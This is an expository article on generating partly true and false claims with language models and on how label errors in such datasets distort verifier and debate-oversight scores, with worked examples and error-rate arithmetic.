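# Generating mixed true and false claims with language models, and checking that their labels are right

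## What a partly true paragraph is and what its label says

Language models can write thousands of statements about a document, and researchers ask them for both true and false ones. The statements, each labeled "true" or "false", make up a dataset. Developers use such datasets to test whether a person or a program can tell the true statements from the false ones, and to train programs to do it. The most important false statements are nearly true, since almost any system catches a crude error. They are also the hardest to label correctly, because a second reading of the document may show that a statement that seemed slightly wrong is right.

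The document is the *source text*. A *claim* is a statement that someone can judge true or false, and a paragraph usually contains several. Take this invented source text, about a town that does not exist:

> The town of Tolver opened its first public library in March 1911, in two rooms above the fish market. Ada Pring, a retired schoolteacher, ran it without pay for nine years. In 1914 a leaking roof ruined about a third of the books, most of them novels. The council voted in 1916 to put up a new building on Mill Street, and the library moved there in 1919. Pring resigned the following year, after the council refused to buy new copies of the novels.

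Asked for an accurate paragraph about it, a language model might return this:

> Tolver's first public library opened in 1911 above the fish market. Ada Pring, a former teacher, looked after it as a volunteer. A leaking roof ruined about a third of its books in 1914, and five years later the library moved to a new building on Mill Street. Pring resigned in 1920.

Asked for a version with one subtle error, it might return this:

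> Tolver's first public library opened in 1911 above the fish market. Ada Pring, a former teacher, looked after it as a volunteer. A leaking roof ruined roughly a third of its books in 1914, and two years later the library moved to a new building on Mill Street. Pring resigned in 1920.

Only one word has changed, from "five" to "two", so the claim now dates the library's move to 1916, two years after 1914, instead of 1919. A hurried reader may miss the error because the source text mentions 1916 right beside the new building, but that is the year the council voted.

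The *intended label* is the verdict that the model was told to produce, which is true for the paragraph with "five" and false for the paragraph with "two". It records an instruction that the model may not have followed. A *label error* is a recorded label that differs from the verdict careful checking would give. The claim that the library moved after two years is a *distractor*, a false claim written so that readers will mistake it for a true one. The distractor and its true version form a *minimal pair*, a true and a false claim about the same matter that differ as little as possible.

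In *One Thousand and One Pairs*, Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) required readers to write pairs of this kind for NoCha, a dataset of claims about novels. Pairing helps reviewers quickly see whether the false claim is so similar to the true one that it might also be true, or is only a matter of opinion. It also reduces the credit a system can get by guessing. Under *pair accuracy*, a system gets credit only when it judges both claims in a pair correctly, so a system that always answers "true" gets half of the claims right but none of the pairs.

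### One false claim is enough

The paragraph with "two" makes roughly nine claims, though the count depends on how finely one divides it: that the library was the town's first, that it opened in 1911, that it was above the fish market, that Pring had been a teacher, that she was a volunteer, that a leak ruined about a third of the books in 1914, that the library moved two years later, that the building on Mill Street was new, and that Pring resigned in 1920. Eight of these are true. The label is still "false" because builders of these datasets apply a *conjunction rule*, under which a paragraph counts as true only if every claim in it is true. The rule follows the ordinary logic of "and", in which "A and B and C" is false if C is false, even if A and B are true. A *partially true claim* is a paragraph or claim that is false as a whole although some or most of its parts are true.

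*MiniCheck* (2024), a paper on small models that check text against documents, applies the rule to a single sentence. The sentence summarises an interview by saying that some airlines argue that weather and labour problems are beyond their control, but experts disagree. It splits into four smaller facts, because the airlines make the argument about both weather and labour and, according to the sentence, experts reject both points. In the interview, the expert accepts the airlines' point about weather and objects only to what they say about labour. One of the four facts is therefore wrong, so the whole sentence counts as unsupported. The paper applies the same rule automatically to label its training data. If a document does not support a particular fact, every combination of facts that includes it gets the label 0, while a combination that leaves it out can still get the label 1.

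Professional fact-checkers often give finer verdicts than "true" or "false". *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, mentions a six-point "Truth-O-Meter", a five-point scale ending in "uncheckable" and verdicts written as prose, with no agreed way to convert one into another. The Tolver paragraph would probably land near the top of a graded scale. The conjunction rule labels it "false", the same as a paragraph that gets everything wrong, so the label doesn't show how much of the text is wrong.

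### Errors in the links between facts

A paragraph can also be wrong about how its facts relate, even when each fact is right. Karpinska and colleagues give an example in their instructions to NoCha's annotators: "Martha marries Jonathan Strong, an art broker, despite her romantic ties with Patrick." Martha does marry Strong, and she later becomes involved with Patrick. The only error is the word "despite", which implies that she was already involved with Patrick when she married.

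The instructions include the Martha claim as an example of the kind that is hard for models. Each false claim had to be "indisputably false as a whole" but still contain something true. Annotators were supposed to avoid swapping one name for another at random, which does not make a claim hard to check.

The same thing is easy to do to Tolver. "Pring resigned in 1920, and the council then refused to buy new copies of the novels" contains two true facts in the wrong order. In the source text, the refusal comes first and looks like a reason for the resignation. Reversing the order makes the refusal look more like an afterthought, or even spite.

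The conjunction rule can handle such cases if the links between facts count as claims too. Here, the claim that the refusal followed the resignation is false. In practice, methods that split a text into separate facts tend to lose these links. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, demonstrated this with texts that put true events in a false order. In their opening example, Mike's violence comes first, and the breakup and Amy's outing with John come later. The rearranged version puts the outing before the violence, so that Amy seems to have provoked it. They scored checking methods on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect separation of accurate from rearranged texts. A method that used GPT-4o mini to verify each fact separately scored 50.45. The same model scored 64.23 when it judged each text as a whole, which is still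 poor. GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, so these scores are little evidence of what current models can do. The fact-by-fact method's near-chance score has a more lasting cause, because the method never checks the order of events and so cannot detect when it has changed.

### Supported, contradicted and unsupported

A source text can support a claim, contradict it, or do neither. It *supports* the claim if the claim must be true whenever the text is, as with "Pring received no salary for running the library." It *contradicts* the claim if the two cannot both be true, as with "The library moved to Mill Street in 1916." Otherwise the claim is *unsupported*, as with "Pring had taught at a school in Tolver." Many readers would accept this last claim because it is plausible, but the text calls Pring a retired schoolteacher without saying where she taught.

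A dataset with two labels has no obvious place for unsupported claims. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, stress that failing to support a claim is a weaker condition than contradicting it. They separate a *faithfulness criterion*, which counts a claim as wrong unless the source supports it, from a *factual-correctness criterion*, which counts it as wrong only if the source contradicts it or it is false in the world. Some builders merge the categories. *MiniCheck* labels both contradicted and merely unsupported claims "unsupported", on the grounds that contradictions are rare in its test data. This hides the difference in cases like the airline sentence, where the expert interviewed accepts the point about weather, so the document comes closer to contradicting the summary than to not addressing it.

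A small change in a claim's strength can also leave it unsupported by the source. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) evaluates how models answer questions that their documents only partly cover. Under its marking rules, a paraphrase passes if it keeps the meaning, but a change from "may" to "will", or from "most" to "all", counts as a new and unsupported claim. Added claims count as unsupported even when they are true. By that standard, "all of the ruined books were novels" goes beyond the Tolver text. It is harder to say whether the text contradicts it, because "most" can logically be true when "all" is, but in ordinary speech "most" suggests "not all".

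Mistaking a text's silence for a denial can lead to wrong judgments. The forum post *limited verification can hurt debate oversight* describes an experiment in which a judging model had to settle disputes about a text it could not see, but could question a second model that had the text. The second model could answer only "yes", "no" or "not addressed". Asked whether the text stated that a party had paid a penalty "without dispute", it answered "no". The text recorded the payment and did not mention any dispute, so the correct answer was "not addressed". In about 60 percent of the cases that the larger judging model got right without questions but wrong with them, the second model had declared a true or nearly true statement false.

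### Two ways for a label to fail

A central risk is that the claim written to be false is in fact true, or at least arguable. Suppose a model, told to insert an error, writes that the leak ruined about a third of Tolver's *novels*, where the source text has *books*. The altered claim could still be true. If the library owned 900 books, 600 of them novels, and the leak ruined 300 books, 200 of them novels, then it ruined a third of the books, most of them novels, and also a third of the novels. The altered claim can't be settled from the source text, so a verifier (a person or model that judges claims against a source text) has no good reason to call it false.

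Careful readers can reasonably disagree about whether some other claims are true. For example, "Pring resigned because the council would not replace the novels" is a natural reading of a sentence in which the original wording is only "after". Such a claim is an *ambiguous item*, and labeling it more carefully will not make it a clear case.

*CLIPPER* (Pham, Chang and Iyyer, 2025) reports a real example, found while inspecting claims that a model had written about L. M. Montgomery's *Anne* novels. The model presented as false the claim that Anne rejects three marriage proposals at Redmond College, all because she does not love the men. The reviewers judged it "not entirely false", since Anne did not love them, or did not at first know that she did. Under the conjunction rule a partly true claim is still false, but only if at least one part is definitely false. Here the obvious candidate, the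 reason for the refusals, is open to argument.

The other central risk is that the verdict depends on *outside knowledge*, meaning necessary facts that the source text does not contain. "The library moved to Mill Street in the year after the fighting in the First World War ended" is correct, but a reader has to know that the fighting ended in 1918. Most adults know that, but far fewer could say whether nine years of unpaid service was unusual for a librarian of the period, and nothing in the passage would help them. A model is trained on a great deal besides the source text and can add a background fact of this sort without marking it as an addition. Two verifiers who read equally well may then give different answers because one knows more, so a test of reading becomes partly a test of general knowledge.

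### What the datasets are for

The most direct use of partly true paragraphs is to test and train verifiers, which look for errors in summaries and search answers written by language models. *MiniCheck* cites biographies of 110 to 150 words that each break down into 26 to 41 facts, so checking every fact in one biography against five documents takes 130 to 205 comparisons. To make this checking less expensive, *MiniCheck* generated about 14,000 training examples, added 21,000 from an existing dataset, and trained small models on the mixture. The best of them matched GPT-4's accuracy at a four-hundredth of the cost. A label error in test data distorts the verifier's score, and one in training data trains the verifier to reject a true claim or accept a false one.

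Karpinska and colleagues tested models on claims about novels because judging such a claim may require putting together events hundreds of pages apart. A simpler test, in which a model has to find an unrelated sentence hidden in a long text, measures little more than search. Pham and colleagues generated about 19,000 claims about older novels to train models to judge claims of this kind.

The datasets also supply positions for experiments on *debate*, a method proposed in 2018 for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge who knows less, either a person or a weaker model, decides between them. The hope is that a lie is easier to expose than to defend. To test this, an experimenter has to know which answer is right, and give it to one debater and a wrong answer to the other. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*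 (2023), the answers came from a reading-comprehension test. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only the short excerpts they revealed. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) used language models as the debaters and also withheld the text from its judges so that they would know less than the debaters.

For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about scientific and technological developments unfamiliar to most people. They relied on the judges' lack of expertise instead of hiding text. They also required each debater to keep to one general line of argument, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise exploit loose wording and drift towards the same position, each defending its own statement in terms the other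 could accept. A pair that allows this is a poor test of whether the true statement wins.

How much a wrong label matters here is easy to see from the measure that Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, proposed for comparing debate with its rivals:

score difference = log *p*(true) − log *p*(false)

Here *p*(true) is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after hearing a system argue for it, and *p*(false) is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after hearing a system argue for it. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logs is about 0.29, so the method rewards honesty. If the two labels are swapped in the dataset, the same judgements give −0.29, and the method appears to reward lying.

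A correct true-or-false label may not be enough for this research, because a judge can reject a flawed argument for a reason unrelated to its flaw and still be scored as correct. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) therefore assembled long solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban. Experts had validated some of the solutions and identified the specific error in others. The researchers found few existing datasets that offered both.

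## The logic and arithmetic of labels

A dataset's builder can work out a lot about its labels on paper, before reading a sample or running a model. Calculations below without a cited source are the author's own, and their assumptions are stated beside them.

### Two definitions of a wrong answer

Valjakka and colleagues put the faithfulness and factual-correctness criteria into exact form. They wrote them for answers to short factual questions, so their *R* is a set of reference answers, but it can equally stand for a source text. An answer *a* breaks down into claims, each written *c*. The notation *R* ⊨ *c* means that the reference supports the claim, *R* ⊭ *c* that it does not, and *R* ⊨ ¬*c* that it contradicts the claim. Each criterion returns 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for an acceptable one:

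faithfulness = 1 if *a* contains at least one claim *c* such that *R* ⊭ *c*

factual correctness = 1 if *a* contains at least one claim *c* such that *R* ⊨ ¬*c*, or such that *c* is specific enough to check and is false

Both definitions apply the conjunction rule, so one bad claim is enough, and they differ only in what makes a claim bad. "Specific enough to check" covers details such as dates, names and numbers. "False" means that an annotator judged the claim false, consulting outside sources such as Wikipedia if necessary. Contradiction means a direct conflict of facts rather than a formal logical negation, so "Lyon" contradicts "Paris" when the question asks for France's capital.

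Valjakka and colleagues distinguish four cases. The examples in the table, apart from the first, come from their instructions to annotators.

| Case | Reference | Answer | Faithfulness | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer alone | Paris | "Paris" | acceptable | acceptable |
| Correct answer, false addition | Paris | "Paris, founded in 1887" | wrong | wrong |
| Wrong answer | Paris | "Lyon" | wrong | wrong |
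| Correct answer, true addition | Blue | "Blue, specifically a shade known as cerulean" | wrong | acceptable |

The criteria differ only in the last case. If the reference is true and consistent, it can't support a claim that it contradicts or one that is false, so any claim that fails factual correctness also fails faithfulness. The criteria can therefore give different results only for a claim that the reference neither supports nor contradicts and that is not a checkable falsehood. Such a claim is usually a true addition, but under the definitions it can also be a remark too vague to check, such as "Paris, a city like no other".

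This disagreement arises easily in generated paragraphs. Suppose a model asked for an accurate paragraph about Tolver writes that the library opened three months before the coronation of George V. The library opened in March 1911 and the coronation took place that June, so the addition is true, but the source text doesn't mention the coronation. The intended label "true" is therefore right under factual correctness but wrong under faithfulness. If the model then changes "before" to "after" to produce the false version, the pair has one true and one false version under factual correctness, but both are false under faithfulness. In Valjakka and colleagues' experiments, true additions of this kind caused many of the wrong labels that model judges assigned under a faithfulness rule.

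The assumption that the reference is true fails for fiction. A novel supports many claims that are false in the world, and no outside fact can confirm or refute an invented addition to its plot, so a dataset builder has to decide whether to count a claim as false when the novel neither supports nor contradicts it.

### How small errors add up

Under the conjunction rule, one false claim makes the whole paragraph false, so longer paragraphs labeled "true" are more likely to be mislabeled. Suppose a model writes five claims, each correct with probability 0.98, and errors are independent. The chance that all five are correct is 0.98⁵, or about 0.904. About 9.6% of the paragraphs labeled "true" then contain an unintended error and should be labeled "false", although only 2% of the claims are wrong.

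At the same rate, 17% of nine-claim paragraphs like the one about Tolver would contain an error. So would 41% to 56% of the biographies that *MiniCheck* cites, which have 26 to 41 facts each. For only 1% of five-claim paragraphs to be mislabeled, the model would have to get about 499 claims in 500 right.

In practice, errors probably cluster, because some source texts are harder than others, and clustering lowers the number of affected paragraphs. With five claims per paragraph and 2% of claims wrong, the share of paragraphs containing an error ranges from 2%, if every claim in each affected paragraph is wrong, to 10%, if no paragraph has more than one error. The figure of 9.6% is therefore close to the worst case.

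A paragraph labeled "false" is mislabeled only if all its claims are true, including the one meant to contain the planted error. Suppose that altered claim turns out to be true 10% of the time and each of the other four claims is true 98% of the time, all independently. Then 0.10 × 0.98⁴, or 9.2%, of the paragraphs labeled "false" are mislabeled. In another 0.8%, the altered claim is true but the model has accidentally made an error in another claim, so the label is still correct.

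Such luck doesn't help researchers who, like Recchia and colleagues, need to know where the flaw is. Under the same assumptions, another 7% of false paragraphs contain both the planted error and at least one accidental error, so a reader can correctly reject them without noticing the planted one.

Dataset builders often make the false version of a claim by editing the true one. An accidental error in the original then carries over into both versions, unless the edit removes it. Since the false version is still correctly labeled, accidental errors cause wrong labels almost entirely among the claims labeled "true".

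### What label errors do to a score

Let *a* be a system's real accuracy and *e* the share of labels that are wrong. With only two possible labels, a system matches the recorded label if both are right or if both are wrong. If the system is no more and no less likely to err on the mislabeled items than on the rest,

measured accuracy = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e* = *e* + *a*(1 − 2*e*)

If a fraction *e* of the labels is wrong, a perfect system scores 1 − *e*, and a system that guesses still scores 50%. The gap between two systems is multiplied by 1 − 2*e*. With 5% label error, systems with real accuracies of 95% and 90% score 90.5% and 86%, so a five-point gap becomes 4.5 points. With 10% label error, the gap becomes four points, and the systems stay in the same order in both cases.

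*LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (2025), a paper on generating benchmarks automatically, uses a related formula. It assumes that every model matches a wrong label with the same fixed probability, so the gap shrinks only by a factor of 1 − *e*. That assumption suits questions with many options, where a mistaken model will often choose some third answer. With two labels, a mistaken model always matches a wrong label, so a less accurate system gains more undeserved points.

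Fairly few extra test items are needed to make up for label errors that are independent and occur at a known rate. Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, assumed these conditions and derived how many imperfectly labeled test items are worth one perfectly labeled item, a number they found "surprisingly low" for realistic error rates. A rough version of the calculation compares how precisely each kind of test estimates *a*. For a system that is 90% accurate and a known label error rate of 5%, about 1.65 noisy items carry as much information as one clean item.

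Label errors distort scores more when one class is much more common than the other and most of the errors put its members in the rarer class. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) simulated diagnostic models scored against labels produced by a language model. When one in ten patients had the disease and 10% of the healthy patients were wrongly labeled ill, a perfect diagnostic model appeared to find only about 53% of the cases. Among 1,000 patients, for example, 100 are ill and another 90 are wrongly labeled ill, so the perfect model flags only 100 of the 190 labeled cases. Similarly, if one in ten claims in a collection of summaries were false and 10% of the true claims were wrongly labeled false, a perfect verifier would seem to miss nearly half of the false claims.

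### When the label and the system share a mistake

The formula for measured accuracy holds only if the tested system's errors are independent of the label errors. That is doubtful when one language model wrote the labels and another is being tested. If the first model misreads a passage, it may write a false claim and label it true. A tested model that misreads the passage in the same way will also call the claim true and be marked correct, while a model that reads the passage correctly will be marked wrong.

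Write *s* for the share of items on which both the label and the system are wrong. The system and the label are then both right on *a* − *e* + *s* of the items, and adding the cases where both are wrong gives

measured accuracy = *a* − *e* + 2*s*

This holds for any two-label test, whether or not the system's errors are independent of the label errors. Suppose 5% of the labels are wrong. System A is right 92% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to those in the labels, so *s* is 0.4% and it scores 87.8%. System B is right 90% of the time but repeats four fifths of the label errors, so *s* is 4% and it scores 93%. System B is less accurate than System A but scores higher, and its score is above its real accuracy.

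In the extreme case, the better system shares none of the label errors and the worse one shares all of them, so the better system's measured score falls by *e* and the worse one's rises by *e*. Any measured lead smaller than 2*e* could therefore be the wrong way round. The amount by which *s* exceeds its value under independence is a covariance. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) proves a related lemma that links a classifier's measured error to its real error through a covariance term.

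Language models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Agreement was higher for models from the same company and for pairs of more accurate models, even when those came from different companies. In a true-or-false test, two models that both get an item wrong must give the same answer, so shared error there depends on whether models fail on the same items, which the 60% figure doesn't measure.

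The same researchers tested this more directly by using one model's answers as the answer key for the others. Each key inflated the scores of models less accurate than the one that produced it, because wrong answers that matched the key counted as correct. In several cases, the inflation was largest for models from the same company as the key's model. Each key also lowered the scores of more accurate models. A dataset labeled by an older model can therefore lower a newer model's score on questions where the newer model has improved.

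*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) describes a small model trained and tested on labels from a single generating model, so the test labels carry the same kind of error as the training labels. A labeler from a different model family agreed with 96.5% of the 1,065 test labels. The other 3.5% is an imperfect estimate of label error, because the second labeler's answer could be the wrong one, and because the comparison misses every item on which both labelers made the same mistake. The paper estimates that random errors at that rate would lower accuracy by 0.1 points, and that errors favoring an easily confused option would lower it by 1.3 points.

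Medical statisticians have studied the problem for longer, since they often have to judge a new test against an older, imperfect one. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a constructed example in which the older test finds half of the real cases and raises no false alarms. A new test that really finds 80% of cases appears to find 80% if its misses are unrelated to those of the older test. If the two tend to miss the same patients, with a correlation of 0.4, it appears to find 96%. In simulations in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, the estimated difference between two new tests, which determines how they rank, was badly biased only when one of them strongly shared the errors of the test they were judged against and the other did not.

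That condition explains why label errors often don't change rankings. *BigO(Bench)* (2025), a benchmark of how well models handle the running time and memory use of code, found very few ranking reversals even when about 15% of its labels were corrupted. It attributes this to a wrong label lowering every model's score, so that the error largely cancels out of the differences between scores. This reasoning assumes that the models are about equally likely to match the wrong label, so it fails if one of them is related to the labeler.

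Label errors can favor one model over others. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found an apparent example in a model that scores the quality of other models' answers. On items the researchers had identified as mislabeled, it agreed with the wrong label 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. If it and a typical rival were equally good on the correctly labeled items, a benchmark with 5% of such labels would show it two points ahead. Its training data may have included benchmark items, or its developers may have tuned it towards the benchmark, but its answers alone aren't enough to tell which. Correcting labels can leave some rankings unchanged and reverse others. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021), the order of image classifiers held overall but reversed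 on the mislabeled images.

Solving the formula for *a* does not correct for shared errors, because *s* is unknown. Statisticians have methods for correcting a test's measured accuracy when the reference is imperfect. In the simulations in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, every method examined performed poorly when the errors of the test and the reference were related.

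### Why guessing earns 25% on pairs

A system that labels each claim by coin toss gets both claims in a pair right with probability ½ × ½, so chance accuracy on pairs is 25%.

A system can score below that level without being unusually bad at judging single claims, because giving the same verdict to both members of a pair never earns credit. Doing so often probably explains why all five of the freely downloadable models that Karpinska and colleagues tested in 2024 scored below it, one of them at 3.9%.

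Pair accuracy is never higher than ordinary accuracy. A system that correctly labels 90% of the true claims and 90% of the false ones gets between 80% and 90% of the pairs right, depending on how often two mistakes fall in the same pair. If its mistakes are independent, it gets 81%.

Label errors also lower scores more when claims are scored in pairs, because one wrong label spoils the whole pair. If a planted error fails to make its claim false, both claims are true, and a perfect system that marks them both true gets no credit. If 5% of labels on each side are wrong, independently, then 9.75% of pairs contain a wrong label and a perfect system scores just over 90%. It would score 95% if claims were scored one at a time.

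### Why hard items collect bad labels

Builders who want a difficult test often run a strong model on their items and keep the ones where it disagrees with the label. But the model can disagree because the label is wrong, as well as because the model is mistaken.

Suppose 5% of the labels on 1,000 items are wrong, and a verifier judges 95% of the claims correctly, with errors unrelated to the label errors. On average, the verifier disputes 47.5 of the 50 bad labels because it judges those claims correctly. It also disputes 47.5 of the 950 good labels by mistake. On average, then, half of the 95 disputed items have bad labels. A builder who keeps only the disputed items raises the label error from 5% to about 50%, and a system that judged every claim correctly would score only about 50% on them.

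In general, the share of bad labels among the disputed items is *ae* / (*ae* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *e*)), where *a* is the verifier's accuracy. It rises steeply as verifiers improve:

| Verifier's accuracy | Items disputed, at 5% label error | Share of disputed items with bad labels |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 23% | 17% |
| 90% | 14% | 32% |
| 95% | 9.5% | 50% |
| 99% | 5.9% | 84% |

Requiring several models to fail raises the share of bad labels further. If an item is kept only when two 95% accurate verifiers with unrelated errors both contradict its label, 95% of the kept items have bad labels. Real verifiers share some errors, so the actual share would be lower, but it would still rise.

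In two of the datasets used by Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, the task is to decide whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it or does neither. They removed the items that simple classifiers built on a given model could easily label, and repeated this with 18 models. On one of the two datasets, most systems scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. Stronger filtering models left items on which the five original annotators had agreed less. Low agreement can mean that an item is hard, ambiguous or mislabeled, and the experiment couldn't distinguish these causes. Filtering also unfairly penalized systems derived from the filtering model, nearly all of which fell several places in the ranking.

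Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, was built with a filter of this sort, which rejected questions that leading models could already answer. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rechecked the set, passing only 668 questions unchanged, repairing 1,143 and leaving 689 unresolved. The filter may not be the only reason so few passed, because questions at that level are difficult to write and check anyway.

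If enough systems have taken a test, their answers can help distinguish hard items from mislabeled ones. Better systems match the label more often than weaker ones when a hard item is labeled correctly, but less often when an item is mislabeled. Land and Bikel used this pattern to measure how suspect each label was, based on 114 models' answers to about 21,000 items. For each item, they fitted two curves relating a model's general ability to its chance of matching the label, one required to approach 100% for the most capable models and the other 0%. An item was suspect if the second curve fitted better. Of the 200 most suspect items, excluding those with no single best answer, 95% were mislabeled. A simpler method, ranking items by how many of the ten best models gave answers that differed from the label, did nearly as well, at 91.5%.

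Those percentages are partly circular, because a language model classified items as mislabeled by combining the answers of several strong models. If the strong models all misread a passage, the method would count a correct label as wrong.

The opposite filter keeps only the items on which a strong verifier agrees with the label. In the example with 1,000 items, it cuts label error from 5% to about 0.3%. But it also removes every item that is too hard for the verifier, and the wrong labels that remain are the ones that match the verifier's mistakes.

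### How many items to check by hand

These calculations are of little use without an estimate of *e*, and the simplest way to get one is to have people check a random sample. A small sample can easily miss bad labels. If 5% of labels are bad, a random sample of 20 items has a 36% chance of containing none of them, and it takes 59 items to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

Suppose a reviewer checks *n* items and finds no errors. If the real error rate is *r*, the chance of that result is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Rates that make this chance less than 5% are implausible, so the upper limit is the *r* at which (1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *r*) ≈ −3.0. Since ln(1 − *r*) is close to −*r* for small rates, the upper limit is about 3/*n*. If the reviewer finds no errors, the upper limit is therefore about 10% for 30 items, 3% for 100 and 1% for 300.

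When a checked sample contains errors, it gives a range for the error rate. A second group of readers checked 152 of Karpinska and colleagues' claims and agreed with the recorded label on 148. Treating the four disagreements as label errors gives an error rate of 2.6%, with a 95% interval from about 0.7% to 6.6%. Estimating a rate near 5% to within two percentage points either way takes about 460 items, and estimating it to within one point takes about 1,800.

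These figures assume that the items are independent, but claims about the same source text are not. Karpinska and colleagues' 152 claims came from six books, with one new reader for each book, so one careless reader or one confusing plot could shift the result. A standard adjustment divides the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of claims per source text and *ρ* is the correlation between errors in the same text. With 30 claims from each of ten texts and a correlation of only 0.05, 300 checked claims give about as much information as 120 independent ones.

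The sample must also be random. Checking only suspicious items finds many errors for little effort, but it reveals little about the rest. Northcutt and colleagues had an algorithm flag doubtful photographs in ImageNet, a widely used image dataset, and human checkers confirmed errors amounting to about 6% of the whole set. Experts then examined 1,000 photographs that the algorithm had not flagged and found problems with the labels of 16%, often because the photograph fitted more than one label. These findings raised the estimate for the whole set to nearly 20%.

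Finally, the reviewer has to be more reliable than the labels. A reviewer who notices only 80% of bad labels raises the limit from 3/*n* to 3.75/*n*, and one who wrongly disputes 2% of good labels will report an error rate of about 2% even if every label is right. Two annotators following Valjakka and colleagues' instructions disagreed on 29 of 300 answers, so one person reading each answer once can't establish a label error rate of 1%.

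The right sample size depends on the claim the benchmark has to support. If the label error rate is *e*, shared errors can reverse any lead smaller than 2*e*, so a two-point lead is safe in the worst case only if *e* is below 1%. Establishing that takes about 300 independent, reliably checked items with no bad labels, or about 475 if one label is bad.

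## How builders generate subtly false text, and what their own checks found

For most datasets, the only published estimate of label error comes from the builders, who read a few hundred of their own items and report how many were labeled correctly. The reliability of that estimate depends on how they made the text. An edit meant to make a claim false can leave it true, a rewrite can add an unrequested error, and the version meant to be accurate can depart from the source text. Each procedure makes some of these mistakes more likely than others, and builders who check a sample find only the mistakes they are looking for.

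### Trigger words that changed the answer

Researchers used language models to write deceptive claims before those models could reliably follow written instructions. In *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020) wanted to generate claims that would fool a fact-checking model they had trained on FEVER, a collection of 185,445 claims that people wrote by altering Wikipedia sentences. Each claim is labeled "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information".

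An existing technique searched for a *trigger*, a single word that changes the model's verdict when added to the front of almost any claim. Adding "nothing" to supported claims cut the model's score from 0.94 to 0.02, where 1 is perfect. But "nothing" also changes what a claim means, so the model's new verdict, "refuted", was often correct and the recorded label was wrong. Eight of the 18 strongest triggers were negation words.

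Atanasova and colleagues therefore added a second model that rates how close two sentences are in meaning, and searched for words that fooled the fact-checker while keeping this rating high. With the ten best trigger words for making supported claims look refuted, the fact-checker's average score was 0.06 before this change and 0.70 after it. Much of the first attack's success probably came from changing the claims' correct labels, although the new requirement also left fewer words to choose from.

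A sentence with a stray word at the front rarely makes sense, so the researchers had GPT-2, a language model from 2019, write new claims instead. They gave it a piece of evidence and five trigger words, and kept a claim only if it contained a trigger and a separate model classified it as having the intended label. Two annotators labeled the 312 resulting claims by hand, and a third settled their disagreements. Against these hand labels, the intended labels scored 58.9 out of 100 on macro F1, which averages performance over the three labels. Random guessing would score about 33. Using the meaning-preserving triggers raised the score only from 56.6 to 60.7. All these claims had passed the model's check, so passing it was poor evidence that a label was right.

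People also found the labels hard to assign. Agreement between the first two annotators was 0.38, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, GPT-2 was given evidence that Uganda is in the African Great Lakes region and wrote "Uganda is against the African Great Lakes region." The paper lists this claim as refuted, but a reader could just as reasonably call it meaningless.

Newer models write much better sentences, so the 58.9 is mainly of historical interest. The aim has also changed. Atanasova and colleagues needed edits that did not change the true answer, whereas later builders mostly want edits that make a true claim false. Their main risk is that the edit is too small to change the answer.

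### Replacing one fact

The simplest way to make a true sentence false is to change one fact in it. Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?*, started with sentences that were each paired with a *triple*, a fact written as subject, relation and object. One triple gives Scotland as the birthplace of the musician Paul Mounsey. A language model first paraphrased the sentence, keeping the object word: "Paul Mounsey released NahooToo as his second album as a musician from Scotland." It then replaced only that word with a false but plausible one, "Ireland". This produced one true and one false sentence for each of the 26,803 originals.

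The researchers read 100 random sentences from the true set written by GPT-3.5 Turbo and found that 99% were true. In a similar check of the false set, they found that 99% were false. These results are plausible because the model changes only the single phrase known to carry the fact, which leaves little room for a second error.

The method can still fail when a relation has more than one right answer. Suppose the original sentence says that France borders Switzerland. Replacing "France" with "Austria" is meant to make the sentence false, but the new sentence is also true. The sentences cover 41 relations, so a sample of 100 contains two or three sentences per relation on average. If the method regularly failed for one relation, a sample of that size could easily miss it.

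Paraphrasing can slightly change the meaning of even the true sentences. The original sentence about Mounsey describes him as a Scottish musician. The paraphrase, read literally, could mean that NahooToo was his second album since becoming "a musician from Scotland". This wouldn't count as false, but it is less precise than the original, and a model has many more chances to introduce such changes in a longer text.

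Kadotani and colleagues also tested whether these planted errors resemble the ones models make on their own. They hid the replaced word and had a model fill the gap. The model chose the same false word 3.17% of the time, compared with about 0.8% by chance. Because about 97% of the planted errors did not match, the test is only weak evidence that the dataset represents natural mistakes.

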